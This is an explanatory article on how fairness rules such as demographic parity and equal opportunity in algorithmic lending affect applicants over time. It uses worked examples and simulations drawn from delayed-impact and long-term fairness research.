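# Long-run effects of fairness rules in algorithmic decisions: investment, delayed impact and reputation

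## What is a fairness rule, and how can it change the people it judges?

Banks, employers, universities and online sellers use algorithms to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, an interview, a place or an offer. A fairness rule is a constraint on these decisions intended to protect a group, such as women or a racial minority. Computer scientists have proposed many such rules and methods for making algorithms satisfy them.

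Most checks of a fairness rule cover one batch of people at one moment, but people change over time. A borrower who repays a loan comes back with a better credit record, and a school leaver who hears that a college rarely admits people like her may never apply. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) asked whether rules commonly assumed to protect a group still benefit it after such changes.

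### One lender, twenty applicants

Lending is the standard example in this field, mostly because the stakes for both sides are easy to quantify. A lender wants to lend to people who will repay, but cannot know in advance who they are. It therefore uses a score, a number that summarises how likely a person is to repay a loan. American FICO credit scores run from 300 to 850, and *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) gives 620 as a common cut-off for prime-rate loans. The lender accepts people who reach this cut-off, or threshold, and rejects the rest. The score is only a rough guide, so some people above the threshold default and some below it would have repaid.

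To keep the arithmetic easy, let the score here run from 0 to 100 and equal the applicant's percentage chance of repaying. For the money, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt, in *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, use a loan that earns the bank $300 if the borrower repays and costs it $700 if the borrower defaults. With those figures, an applicant with score *s* brings an expected profit, in dollars, of

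300 × *s*/100 − 700 × (1 − *s*/100) = 10*s* − 700,

which is zero at a score of 70. A lender that cares only about profit therefore accepts everyone from 70 upwards. This is the unconstrained rule, the decision rule that maximises the institution's own gain when nobody imposes a fairness rule on it.

Now suppose twenty people apply, ten from a disadvantaged group A and ten from group B. The letter d marks somebody who would default.

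| Group | Scores, highest first | Would repay |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80, 75d, 70, 65, 55d, 30, 25d, 20d, 15d, 10d | 4 of 10 |
| B | 95, 95, 95, 90, 90, 80d, 75, 65, 60d, 55 | 8 of 10 |

The last column gives each group's qualification rate, the share of its members who are qualified: 40% in A and 80% in B. (A real lender would not know these outcomes in advance, and would never learn them for the people it rejected.)

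With the threshold at 70, the lender accepts three people from A and seven from B, so the selection rates are 30% and 70%. The true positive rate is the share of a group's good borrowers who get a loan, which is two out of four in A (50%) and six out of eight in B (75%). The false positive rate is the share of bad borrowers who get a loan, which is one out of six in A (17%) and one out of two in B (50%). The false positive rate for B deserves little weight because the group has only two bad borrowers, so a different decision about one of them would change the rate by 50 percentage points.

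### Three fairness rules

Equal treatment forbids the lender from using group membership, so everyone faces the same threshold. In the example, the unconstrained rule already complies, because a score of 70 means the same chance of repayment in both groups. If the same score meant different chances of repayment in the two groups, a profit-maximising lender would want a separate threshold for each, which equal treatment would forbid.

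Equal treatment is appealing because two people with the same score get the same decision. But an algorithm can sort people by group without ever seeing the group, because other information, such as where someone lives or what their medical or education record contains, often correlates with race or gender. Even without such correlations, a good borrower in this example has a one in two chance of a loan in group A and a three in four chance in group B.

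Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, goes after exactly that gap. It requires equal true positive rates:

Pr(accepted | would repay, group A) = Pr(accepted | would repay, group B).

The cheapest way to comply in the example is to lower group A's threshold from 70 to 65. One more good borrower then gets a loan, which raises the share of good borrowers in A who get loans to three out of four, the same as in B. The lender gives up $50 of expected profit, because a loan at a score of 65 loses that much on average. Bad borrowers in the two groups still have unequal chances of getting a loan. A stricter rule, equalised odds, would also require the false positive rates to match.

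Demographic parity ignores repayment and requires equal selection rates:

Pr(accepted | group A) = Pr(accepted | group B).

Any common rate satisfies the rule. A lender that wants to lose as little as possible would pick 50% here, lowering the threshold to 55 in group A and raising it to 90 in group B.

| Rule | Threshold, A / B | Selection rate, A / B | True positive rate, A / B | False positive rate, A / B | Expected profit |
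|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained (also meets equal treatment) | 70 / 70 | 30% / 70% | 50% / 75% | 17% / 50% | $1,450 |
| Equal opportunity | 65 / 70 | 40% / 70% | 75% / 75% | 17% / 50% | $1,400 |
| Demographic parity | 55 / 90 | 50% / 50% | 75% / 62.5% | 33% / 0% | $1,100 |

Parity has reversed the gap among good borrowers, who now do worse in group B than in group A. It also reaches equality partly by denying loans to two people in B who would have received them under the unconstrained rule, one of whom would have repaid.

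No row of the table satisfies all three rules, and better prediction would not change that. A lender with perfect foresight would accept exactly the people who will repay. Its true positive rate would be 100% in both groups, so equal opportunity would hold. But it would accept 40% of group A and 80% of group B, which violates parity. It could restore parity only by rejecting people in B who would repay or accepting people in A who would not. Hardt and colleagues consider this a serious flaw in parity. They add that a lender can satisfy parity by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each.

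Schwöbel and Remmers (2022), in *The Long Arc of Fairness*, are less troubled by the conflict. They argue that parity expresses the ethical principle of representation, that equal opportunity expresses the principle of equal chances for the qualified, and that formal analysis cannot determine which principle to adopt. They also see a problem with equal opportunity. Wealth makes it easier to repay a loan, so a bank that lends only to the wealthy will make few errors, while people from poorer families never get the loan that might have made them wealthier. The qualifications that equal opportunity takes as given may therefore result from earlier decisions.

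A score can also work better for one group than for another. Fu, Aseri and colleagues, in *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, describe a bank with ten applicants in each of two groups and one threshold for all, an estimated 50% chance of repayment. The bank approves 60% of the regular group and 50% of the protected group. Among applicants who would repay, it approves 71.4% and 50%. The gap arises in this example because the algorithm separates good from bad borrowers less well in the protected group. Wattenberg and colleagues describe two groups that are equally likely to repay but whose scores have different spreads. A single profit-maximising threshold still gives one group fewer loans. If the two distributions were identical, one threshold would satisfy all three rules.

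When the distributions differ, equal opportunity and parity generally require a separate decision rule for each group, which is called decoupling. Group-specific thresholds are legally risky in the United States, but the Philadelphia Fed's *Advancing Fairness in Lending Through Machine Learning* considers them as a way to give more creditworthy people in poorer areas access to credit. It also warns of costs to both lenders and borrowers.

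### Static and dynamic evaluation

Every figure in the table above comes from a static evaluation, which counts the results after the lender decides once about each applicant on a fixed list. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) observe in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* that most work on algorithmic fairness takes this approach and assumes that both the environment and the system stay constant.

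A dynamic evaluation lets a rule's decisions change the pool of applicants and then evaluates the rule again. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) calculate a rule's cost to the lender and its unfairness first on the data available before anyone uses the rule, and then on the population that the rule has produced. In the second calculation, two rules that started with the same applicants are applied to different applicants. A rule that looked expensive beforehand may have produced better or worse borrowers.

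A decision rule's delayed impact is the change it causes in a group's scores or well-being after the decisions are made. In the example, demographic parity gives group A five loans. Three borrowers repay and their scores rise, while two default and their scores fall. The static table shows the 50% selection rate but not these later changes. Whether A's average score rises or falls depends on how much a repayment adds and how much a default subtracts, and a fairness rule can leave the group it protects worse off than no rule would.

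The same choice of viewpoint comes up outside lending. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) uses the example of admission to a violin programme. One can compare decisions across this year's applicants, or examine how those decisions affect the applicants' later development and the community they come from.

How far ahead a model should look is a matter of judgement. Liu and colleagues follow the population for a single step. They reason that designers will usually review a system after some known period, and that over longer periods the wider economy may matter more than the lender's decisions. Other models repeat the process until it reaches an equilibrium, a state in which people's choices and the institution's rule are best responses to each other. An equilibrium is stable if small disturbances die out.

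Dynamic evaluation needs a model of how decisions change people, which a snapshot of the population does not provide. Liu and colleagues, for instance, assume that a rejected applicant's score stays the same on average, though they note that a refused credit inquiry can in reality lower it slightly. An analyst who doubts the model could learn the effects by experiment, but that means making some decisions at random, which is hard to defend in bail decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues give these difficulties as the reason researchers still commonly assess rules on static, historical data.

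### How decisions feed back

The feedbacks fall roughly into those that act on people and those that act on the firm's profit. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) offers a useful way to tell many of them apart, based on which part of the process the decision alters: who turns up, what they are really like, what the institution can observe about them, their outcomes, or what the algorithm learns.

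Three of the feedbacks act on people.

- Accepted people's scores change. A loan can pay for training and lead to a raise, or turn into a debt that drags the borrower down, and the credit score follows.
- People respond to the rule before they apply. Some invest, which means taking a costly action that makes them better qualified, such as training; others game the score, which means paying to raise it without becoming any better qualified, for example by opening extra credit lines in order to look creditworthy.
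- People leave. Members of a group with a low admission rate may stop applying, and in the extreme case the group disappears from the pool of candidates altogether.

Investment can be hard to distinguish from gaming. If a student spends a year on mathematics because a college has published its admission criteria, she has invested, whereas a student who spends the year on exam technique has mostly gamed the criteria if the technique doesn't help in her later studies. Both get higher test scores, so the college can't tell from the scores alone which student invested.

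The terms of acceptance can matter as well as the acceptance itself. If a lender charges an applicant a higher interest rate because it judges them risky, the larger payments make default more likely. A default is then recorded in the data and seems to confirm the original judgement.

The other two feedbacks act on profit.

- The firm spends more or less on accuracy. Better data and better models cost money, and a fairness rule changes how much the firm earns from telling good applicants from bad, so it also changes how much the firm is willing to spend.
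- Opinions of the firm spread. Customers tell one another which firms serve people like them, and demand moves accordingly.

Accuracy also depends on whom the firm has accepted in the past. A lender observes repayment only among its own borrowers, and an employer learns how skilled people are only if it hires them. A group that is rarely accepted therefore contributes little data, and the algorithm may keep predicting poorly for that group.

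The spread of opinion depends on perceived unfairness, which is people's judgement that an algorithm is unfair. An algorithm could satisfy a statistical test such as equal opportunity and still seem unfair to customers. A firm's reputation cost is the profit it loses because people think its decisions are unfair. *Algorithmic Discrimination in Service* (2020) models this cost by letting service providers' consumers talk to each other and switch to a competitor. Some of the effect is spillover, meaning that it reaches people, products or firms that the decision did not directly involve. For example, someone who never applied for a loan can hear that another person was refused and choose a different bank.

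A feedback that starts with either people or profit can go on to affect the other. When borrowers' scores fall, the lender's profit falls too, because those borrowers are next year's applicants. When a firm spends less on its algorithm, the algorithm makes more mistakes, which include turning away some good applicants. Several feedbacks can also run at once, and some can improve matters. If a score starts out underrating one group, lending to its members can produce repayment records that correct the score, provided the lender accepts enough of them.

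## Can a fairness rule harm the group it is meant to help?

A default lowers the borrower's credit score as well as losing the lender money. If a fairness rule leads a lender to approve more people from a disadvantaged group, and too many of the additional borrowers default, the group's scores can fall. Liu and colleagues worked out when this happens, using a model with a single round of decisions.

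### The one-step model

Each applicant has a score *x*. The lender's utility *u*(*x*) is its expected profit from accepting someone with that score. The score change Δ(*x*) is the expected change in that person's score after acceptance. Both *u*(*x*) and Δ(*x*) rise with *x*.

A group's mean change is a sum over all scores:

Δμ = Σ π(*x*) × τ(*x*) × Δ(*x*),

where π(*x*) is the share of the group with score *x*, and τ(*x*) is the probability that the lender accepts such a person. Rejected people count in the average but add nothing to it, because the model leaves their scores unchanged. A rule does active harm to a group if Δμ is negative. It does relative harm if Δμ is lower than under the unconstrained rule, which can happen even while the group's scores are rising.

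Here is an invented example. A repaid loan earns the bank 1 unit and a default costs it 4. Repayment adds 75 points to the borrower's score and default takes off 150. For an applicant whose chance of repayment is ρ,

*u* = ρ − 4(1 − ρ) = 5ρ − 4,

Δ = 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) = 225ρ − 150.

So the bank breaks even at a repayment chance of 80%, and the borrower at about 67%. Three kinds of people apply:

| Applicants | Chance of repayment | Share of group A | Share of group B | Bank's expected profit | Expected score change |
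|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 20% | 90% | +0.5 | +52.5 |
| Middling | 0.7 | 30% | none | −0.5 | +7.5 |
| Weak | 0.5 | 50% | 10% | −1.5 | −37.5 |

A loan to a middling applicant loses the bank money on average but raises the borrower's expected score.

### The outcome curve

A lender that accepts people from the highest score downwards chooses only how far down group A's list to go. Liu and colleagues plot the group's mean change in score against its selection rate and call this the outcome curve. The curve rises as long as the next person on the list can expect to gain points, and then it falls. It cannot rise again, because each further applicant has a lower score than the one before.

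| Selection rate in A | Mean change in A's score | Position on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 | Unconstrained rule |
| 50% | +12.75 | Peak |
| 56% | +10.5 | Relative harm begins |
| 84% | 0 | Active harm begins |
| 90% | −2.25 | Active harm |
| 100% | −6 | Active harm |

When the bank approves between 20% and 56% of group A's applicants, the group does better than it would with no fairness rule. Below 20%, it suffers relative harm because the bank refuses strong applicants who would probably have gained.

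The unconstrained rule cannot cause active harm as long as every loan that is profitable for the lender is also expected to raise the borrower's score. Here the bank requires a repayment chance of at least 80%, and anyone above 67% can expect their score to rise, so everyone the bank accepts can expect to gain. Liu and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that banks are cautious because they lose the whole loan in a default but earn only the interest when the borrower repays.

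A lender that loses less from defaults could do active harm even without a fairness rule. If a default cost this bank only 1 unit, perhaps because somebody else bore most of the loss, it would break even on borrowers with a 50% chance of repayment. It would then lend to people with a 60% chance, who lose 15 points on average.

### When a rule makes the lender accept too many people, or too few

Under demographic parity, the bank must keep both groups' selection rates equal. Raising the rate from 50% to 90% adds weak applicants from group A, who lose the bank 1.5 each on average, and strong applicants from group B, who earn it 0.5 each. This is profitable if B has more than three times as many applicants as A, meaning A makes up less than a quarter of the population. Raising the rate from 20% to 50% adds middling applicants from A, at a loss of 0.5 each, and strong ones from B, at a gain of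 0.5 each, so it is profitable whenever A is the smaller group.

Equal opportunity instead requires the bank to approve good borrowers at the same rate in both groups. With no fairness rule, 94% of B's good borrowers get loans, compared with 28% of A's. The bank can raise A's rate to 94% only by lending to about 93% of the whole group, which is in its interest only if A makes up less than about a fifth of the population.

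| Group A's share of the population | Demographic parity: A's selection rate and mean change | Equal opportunity: A's selection rate and mean change |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 90%, −2.25 | 93%, −3.2 |
| 20% to 25% | 90%, −2.25 | 50%, +12.75 |
| 25% to 50% | 50%, +12.75 | 50%, +12.75 |
| Over 51% | 20%, +10.5 | 20%, +10.5 |

The same rule can therefore move the same group A to the best point on its curve or into active harm, depending on the size of group B. When A is the majority, the bank complies with parity by cutting B's selection rate from 90% to 20%, and A gains nothing.

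Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if lending to A at the rate an unconstrained bank would use for B lowers A's scores, parity does active harm to A whenever A is a small enough share of the population. They prove a similar result for equal opportunity. Small minorities are most at risk because a bank can absorb heavy losses on a small group to keep its profits on a large one.

Liu and colleagues also identify cases in which equal opportunity is safer than parity. If the two groups' score distributions have the same shape but A's is shifted downwards, then under mild further conditions there is a range of population shares for which parity does active harm while equal opportunity improves A's scores. The second row of the table shows the same pattern, although the two distributions in that example have different shapes. Neither rule is safer in general, because Liu and colleagues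 also found settings where equal opportunity does harm and parity helps. In the first row of the table, equal opportunity does slightly more damage.

Equal opportunity can also leave a disadvantaged group, A, with fewer loans than it would get under no rule. Parity never does this if the unconstrained lender accepts a smaller share of A than of the other group, B. The following example adds numbers to one of Liu and colleagues' constructions. The chance of repayment is proportional to the score, and the lender breaks even at a score of 4. In group A, 80% of people score 5 and 20% score 1. In group B, 90% score 5 and 10% score 3. With no rule, the lender accepts only the people who score 5, which is a smaller share of A than of B. But it accepts 95% of the people in A who would repay and only 94% of those in B, because the people it rejects in A would rarely have repaid. Equal opportunity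 compares these two percentages, so it treats A as the favoured group, and the lender may comply by rejecting some of A's best applicants. This outcome requires a lot of inequality within group A.

### The FICO simulation

Liu and colleagues used the FICO dataset to test whether realistic score distributions produce these effects. The dataset comes from the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). According to *Demo*, part of the documentation for the fairness software toolkit Responsibly, the data are aggregate statistics from 2003 on the credit bureau TransUnion's TransRisk score. The dataset is known as FICO because the company FICO created the model behind the score. The sample holds 301,536 scores, and a good borrower is someone who did not fall 90 days behind on any account over the following 18 to 24 months.

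Liu and colleagues compared two groups in a simulated population, Black people (18%) and white non-Hispanic people (82%). As in the example above, repaying a loan raised a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowered it by 150. They tried two lenders, one that lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan and one that lost ten times as much.

When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, parity made the lender lend too much, and the Black group's average score fell. Equal opportunity changed the group's average score by about as much as the unconstrained rule did, and neither caused active harm. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the rules caused active harm. A lender in that position needs a repayment chance of about 91% to break even, so it turns down many people who could expect to gain from a loan, and a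 fairness rule can make it lend to many more people before the additional loans start to do harm.

Liu and colleagues took the score distributions and repayment rates from Federal Reserve data, but chose the score changes themselves. Their finding of active harm depends heavily on that choice.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In March 2025 economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated how much a newly reported student loan delinquency lowers a credit score, using borrowers' records from before the pandemic. The estimates, published on the bank's blog Liberty Street Economics and reported by NBC Philadelphia, were an average drop of 87 points for people who started below 620 and of up to 171 points for people who started with the best scores. Drops in early 2025 were similar in size. According to CBS News' *Student borrowers' credit scores are taking a hit. Here's why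 that matters*, 2.2 million delinquent borrowers lost more than 100 points between January and March, and another million lost at least 150.

A flat penalty of 150 points is therefore plausible for people with good scores but probably too harsh for people with poor ones, who are exactly the people a generous lending rule brings in. If a default cost the weak applicants in the example 87 points, each of them would lose 6 points on average instead of 37.5. Group A's mean change at a 90% selection rate would then be +10.35, almost the same as with no fairness rule, and the active harm would be gone. (Student loans are only one kind of debt, and a late payment that a borrower soon makes good is milder than a lasting default, so the correction is rough.)

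The reward for repayment matters just as much. If repayment earned 37.5 points instead of 75, borrowers would need an 80% chance of repaying to gain on average, the same threshold as the bank's. Every loan to group A beyond those made under the unconstrained rule would then lower the group's mean change.

The assumption that rejection does no harm is the most open to challenge. Liu and colleagues point out that their model reflects wrongful rejection indirectly, because a group gains less and falls further behind when the lender often turns away its good borrowers. They also show how to include harm from rejection, by subtracting the change that follows a rejection from the change that follows a loan. The outcome curve then keeps its general shape, but their results hold only if the unconstrained rule still leaves the group no worse off than before.

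In the example, a fairly small drop in score after each rejection is enough to reverse the result. If the drop were more than about 18 points, group A would do better at a 90% selection rate than at 20%. At 50 points per rejection, A would lose 29.5 points on average under the unconstrained rule, 12.25 at a selection rate of 50%, and 7.25 at 90%. A 50-point drop is surely too large for a single refused credit application, but it could be reasonable if the score stood for a person's prospects more broadly and the loan would have paid for training or a car to get to work. In medicine, the assumption that rejection does no harm can fail completely. Valdrighi and colleagues give the example of a treatment that does nothing for some patients but never harms them, while untreated patients get worse, so accepting more people cannot do harm.

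Scores may also be wrong. Liu and colleagues show that if the lender systematically underestimates how likely group A is to repay, it accepts too few of A's members, both with no fairness rule and under parity. A rule that raises the selection rate then has more room to help. Suppose the middling applicants have an 85% chance of repaying, but the bank rates them at 70%. A loan to one of them is worth 41 points on average to the borrower. With no fairness rule, the bank still turns them all away, and A's mean change stays at +10.5. At a 50% selection rate it would be about +22.9, and even at 90% it would be +7.9, which is relative harm but no longer active harm. A group whose scores are too high doesn't benefit in this way, because a fairness rule would add loans to people who are even less likely to repay than their scores suggest. In the FICO data, repayment rates at the same score differ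 between the two racial groups, so Liu and colleagues gave each group its own repayment curve. They note that mismeasured scores could be the cause of the difference.

The model has one lender and a fixed list of applicants. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) redraws it as a diagram of causes and effects, which makes it easier to add other actors or follow people over several rounds of decisions. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a 2025 model by Cohen and colleagues in which the lender's policy changes both the demand for loans and the mix of people who apply, and fairness rules designed for a fixed population can have unintended consequences for who gains and loses in the long run.

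### Maximising the group's improvement directly

A lender could try to raise group A's scores directly instead of imposing an equality constraint. Liu and colleagues propose maximising the group's mean score change, subject to a limit on how much profit the lender gives up. The best policy is again a threshold. The lender approves A's applicants from the highest score down until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or the limit on lost profit, whichever comes first.

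In the example, group A's mean change peaks at a selection rate of 50%, which costs the bank 0.15 units per member of the group. With a budget of 0.05 units per member, the bank would stop at 30%, where A's mean change is +11.25. The calculation does not involve group B, so B's selection rate stays at 90%.

Maximising A's improvement directly can cost the bank much less than parity. If A is 40% of the population, both policies take A to its peak, an improvement of 12.75. But parity also cuts B's selection rate from 90% to 50%, and the bank's profit falls from 0.31 to 0.13 units per applicant. Under direct maximisation, profit falls only to 0.25. The difference comes from the loans that parity denies to strong applicants in B.

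*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) extends the idea to a lender that values both profit and welfare, with a fixed weight on welfare. The lender predicts both for each applicant and bases its decision on the weighted total. The error in the result is at most a weighted sum of the errors in the two predictions. In the example, a lender that puts enough weight on welfare would accept the middling applicants. It would reject the weak applicants at any weight, because lending to them reduces both profit and welfare, whereas parity can require loans to them.

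Judging whether a fairness rule harms a group requires predicting what a loan does to a person and deciding what counts as an improvement. An average can hide losses to some members. When group A's selection rate goes from 20% to 50%, another 21% of the group repay a loan and gain 75 points each, and another 9% default and lose 150 each. The group's mean score rises by 2.25 points, but it is not obvious that the group is better off. Schwöbel and Remmers want decision-makers to state their ethical goal openly, along with the measure they use for it and the effects they expect. One such goal is the highest average score, which people who care most about the worst-off members of the group might well reject.

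### Judging each rule on the population it creates

Valdrighi and colleagues looked for the opposite case, where a fairer rule turns out better than it first appears for both the lender and the borrowers.

This problem can be framed as performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the population they make predictions about. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that Liu and colleagues' lending model fits this framework directly. It also cites Mishler and Dalmasso, who found that a model can satisfy a fairness test in training and fail it once its decisions have changed the population.

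Valdrighi and colleagues give fairness a weight between 0, where the lender minimises only its own loss, and 1, where it minimises only unfairness. Each weight produces a pair of thresholds for which, on today's data, neither loss nor unfairness can be reduced without increasing the other. They then measure both again on the population that each policy produces. If a policy with a higher fairness weight now does better than one with a lower weight on one measure and no worse on the other, the lower weight was a poor choice for everybody.

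This can happen because of applicants at the lender's break-even point. In the example, the bank expects zero profit from lending to someone with an 80% chance of repaying, so lowering the threshold slightly costs it almost nothing. Suppose that repaying would raise this person's chance of repaying the next loan to 90%. The bank would then expect to earn 0.5 on that loan, and since the person repays the first one with probability 0.8, the expected gain is 0.4. If the person defaults, the bank refuses them next time and loses nothing further. If the bank had rejected them at the start, it would earn nothing from them in the next round. A bank that counts only profits and losses on its loans is therefore better off in the second round if it accepts people slightly below break-even, as long as repaying the first loan makes them at all more likely to repay the next.

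The result depends on the definition of fairness. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish Rawlsian fairness, which reduces the burden on the worst-off group, from egalitarian fairness, which reduces the gap in burden between groups. Egalitarian fairness becomes demographic parity if the burden is a group's rejection rate, and a variant of equal opportunity if the burden is the share of a group's members who would have repaid but get no loan.

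A greater weight on Rawlsian fairness never lowers any group's selection rate. Combined with the reasoning about break-even applicants, this means that if accepting such an applicant from the disadvantaged group leaves them in a state that costs the lender less than rejecting them would, every fairness weight below some positive level is a poor choice. An egalitarian lender can also close the gap by rejecting more people from the advantaged group, but it then loses customers who would have become more profitable. The same conclusion therefore requires that the gain on the disadvantaged group outweigh the loss on the advantaged one, and that the disadvantaged group not overtake the other.

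Valdrighi and colleagues tested this on the FICO data with 500,000 simulated applicants, 12% of them Black and 88% white. Their lender earns 1 on a repaid loan and loses 5 on a default, so it breaks even at a repayment chance of about 83%. With no weight on fairness its threshold for Black applicants is about 655. A default costs 150 points, and they varied the reward for repayment under Rawlsian fairness:

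| Points gained by repaying | Fairness weights below this are poor choices | Threshold for Black applicants at that weight | Repayment chances at which a loan loses the lender money today but raises the borrower's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | about 620 | 80% to 83% |
| 75 | 0.19 | about 580 | 67% to 83% |
| 150 | 0.27 | about 550 | 50% to 83% |

The threshold for white applicants did not move. But under egalitarian fairness, with 75 points for repayment, it rose from about 600 to 700 at a fairness weight near 0.4. The weights have no natural unit, because Valdrighi and colleagues rescaled loss and unfairness before combining them. White applicants are the large majority, so the losses on them outweighed the gains on Black applicants, and the lender's second-round loss was lowest with no weight on fairness.

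These runs also assume that a rejection lowers the applicant's score by 50 points. This assumption doesn't affect the results in the table, although it seems to favour lending. A rejected applicant stays below the threshold with or without the drop, and a rejection costs the lender nothing either way.

Two other choices matter more. One is that the comparison counts the lender's loss on the new population but leaves out what the lender lost while creating it. On a loan to a middling applicant with a 70% chance of repayment, the lender expects to lose 0.5. If repayment raises that chance to 90%, the expected profit on the next loan is 0.35. The second round therefore looks better than it would have after a rejection, but the lender still expects to lose 0.15 over the two rounds. Further repeat business might recover the money. The first loan loses almost nothing if the applicant is very close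 to break-even, but lowering the threshold from 655 to 580 also admits applicants well below that point.

The unfairness measure in the table counts only rejections. Someone who defaults, loses 150 points and gets no second loan counts the same in the new population as someone the lender rejected both times. A Rawlsian lender that put all its weight on this measure would accept everybody, which in the earlier example lowers group A's scores by 6 points on average. Valdrighi and colleagues recognise that reducing rejections is different from improving scores. Borrowers' expected scores rise only if their repayment chances are above their own break-even point, as in the last column of the table. When repayment adds 37.5 points, that range is very narrow, and a lender that accepts borrowers below it reduces rejections but lowers those borrowers' expected scores.

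A lender can even gain from borrowers becoming less likely to repay. This happens when the lender measures its loss by accuracy, so that refusing someone who would have repaid counts as an error just as lending to someone who defaults does. Suppose an applicant has a 50% chance of repaying, and that repaying would leave this chance unchanged while defaulting would cut it to 10% next time. If the lender rejects the applicant now and again next time, the second rejection has a 50% chance of being an error. If it lends now and the applicant defaults, rejecting them next time has only a 10% chance of being an error. Averaged over repayment and default, lending now reduces the chance of an error in the second round from 50% to 30%, because it reduces the applicant's average chance of repaying by the same amount.

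Valdrighi and colleagues ran this extreme case on the FICO data, with scores that could fall by 150 points after a default and never rise. As the fairness weight grew, Black applicants became less qualified and the accuracy-based loss improved, which made small fairness weights look like poor choices. A lender that counted only gains and losses on actual loans saw no such improvement, although the policies and their effects on applicants were identical. A fairness measure based on wrongly rejected applicants has a similar weakness. If rejection damages people's prospects more than default does, a lender can improve its fairness figure by rejecting more people, because those who can no longer repay stop counting as wrongly rejected.

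## What happens when the same rule is applied round after round?

Liu and colleagues analyzed only one round of decisions. A lender that keeps its rule will apply it again next year to applicants whose chances of repaying depend partly on what it decided this year. An effect that is small after one round may fade or keep growing in later rounds.

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) follows people over many rounds by giving them fixed probabilities of improving or slipping back after each decision. Unlike people in models of rational investment, they don't weigh the cost of training against its rewards.

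### Four transition probabilities

In each round a person is either qualified or unqualified, and the lender either accepts or rejects them. The probability that the person will be qualified in the next round depends on both their current qualification and the lender's decision. As before, the lender sees only a score and chooses thresholds that maximise this round's profit, subject to a fairness rule if there is one.

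If α is a group's current qualification rate, its next one is

α′ = (1 − α) × *g*₀ + α × *g*₁,

where *g*₀ is the chance that an unqualified member becomes qualified and *g*₁ is the chance that a qualified member stays qualified. Both are averages over accepted and rejected people, so they change when the lender moves the threshold.

Acceptance can raise or lower these chances. A loan or a job may give people the means to improve, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. But people who have been accepted may see less reason to keep up their qualifications, which the researchers call "lack of motivation".

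They prove that the stronger effect determines what a fairness rule does in the long run, at least for two groups with equally informative scores and different transition probabilities. If the leg-up effect dominates for everyone, demographic parity and equal opportunity never widen the gap in qualification rates and generally narrow it. If lack of motivation dominates, they never narrow it and generally widen it. The disadvantaged group doesn't overtake the other in either case. (The proof assumes that the process has only one equilibrium.)

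### A two-group example

Suppose scores are high, medium or low, and each group's members receive them as follows:

| Score | Qualified people | Unqualified people |
|---|---|---|
| High | 50% | 10% |
| Medium | 40% | 40% |
| Low | 10% | 50% |

The lender gains as much from a qualified borrower as it loses on an unqualified one, so it breaks even when a borrower has a 50% chance of being qualified. A medium score carries no information, so a medium scorer's chance of being qualified is the group's qualification rate. With no fairness rule, the lender accepts high scorers from both groups but medium scorers only from a group in which at least half the members are qualified.

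In group A, an unqualified person has a 10% chance of being qualified next time after a rejection and a 30% chance after an acceptance. For a qualified person, the chances are 50% and 70%. All four figures are 20 percentage points higher in group B. Acceptance therefore raises everyone's chance of being qualified next time. With no fairness rule, the qualification rate settles at 23% in group A and 77% in group B.

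Now the lender has to satisfy equal opportunity, and B makes up 80% of the population. Because qualified people in both groups have the same spread of scores, the rule requires one threshold for all. Most people in the combined population are qualified, so the cheapest way to comply is to start accepting A's medium scorers. Half of A's unqualified members and 90% of its qualified members now get loans, so

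*g*₀ = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 10% = 20%,

*g*₁ = 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 50% = 68%,

and A's next qualification rate is 0.77 × 20% + 0.23 × 68% = 31%.

The lack-of-motivation version swaps the figures for accepted and rejected people. With no rule, A then settles at 41% and B at 59%. The table shows what happens in both versions after the lender adopts equal opportunity. B's rate doesn't change, because the lender treats B as before.

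| Rounds under equal opportunity | Leg-up: A's rate | Leg-up: gap to B | Lack of motivation: A's rate | Lack of motivation: gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 54 points | 41% | 18 points |
| 1 | 31% | 46 points | 33% | 26 points |
| 2 | 35% | 42 points | 31% | 28 points |
| 3 | 37% | 40 points | 30% | 29 points |
| Long run | 38% | 38 points | 29% | 29 points |

A static evaluation could not tell the two versions apart, since the rule raises A's true positive rate from 50% to 90% in both.

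The gap can narrow without making anybody in A better off. If A were 80% of the population, the lender would comply by rejecting B's medium scorers instead. In the leg-up version, B's rate would fall from 77% to 62%, and the gap would again end at 38 points.

To equalize the two groups' long-run qualification rates in the leg-up version, the lender would have to accept everyone in A and no one in B, which would put both rates at 50%. Zhang and colleagues prove that when the groups' transition probabilities differ even more, no threshold policy produces equality. However, raising any of the four probabilities always raises a group's long-run qualification rate. Supporting people after a rejection would be one way to do that.

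### When scores differ, or acceptance helps only some people

The results are more mixed when scores are not equally informative across groups. Zhang and colleagues show that two groups can reach the same qualification rate in the long run without a fairness rule, but that parity or equal opportunity will make their rates diverge if qualified or unqualified people score differently in the two groups. They also study groups with identical transition probabilities in which unqualified people score lower in one group than in the other. With a leg-up effect and a large enough profit on good borrowers, equal opportunity narrows the gap in qualification rates, while parity either narrows it or reverses which group is disadvantaged.

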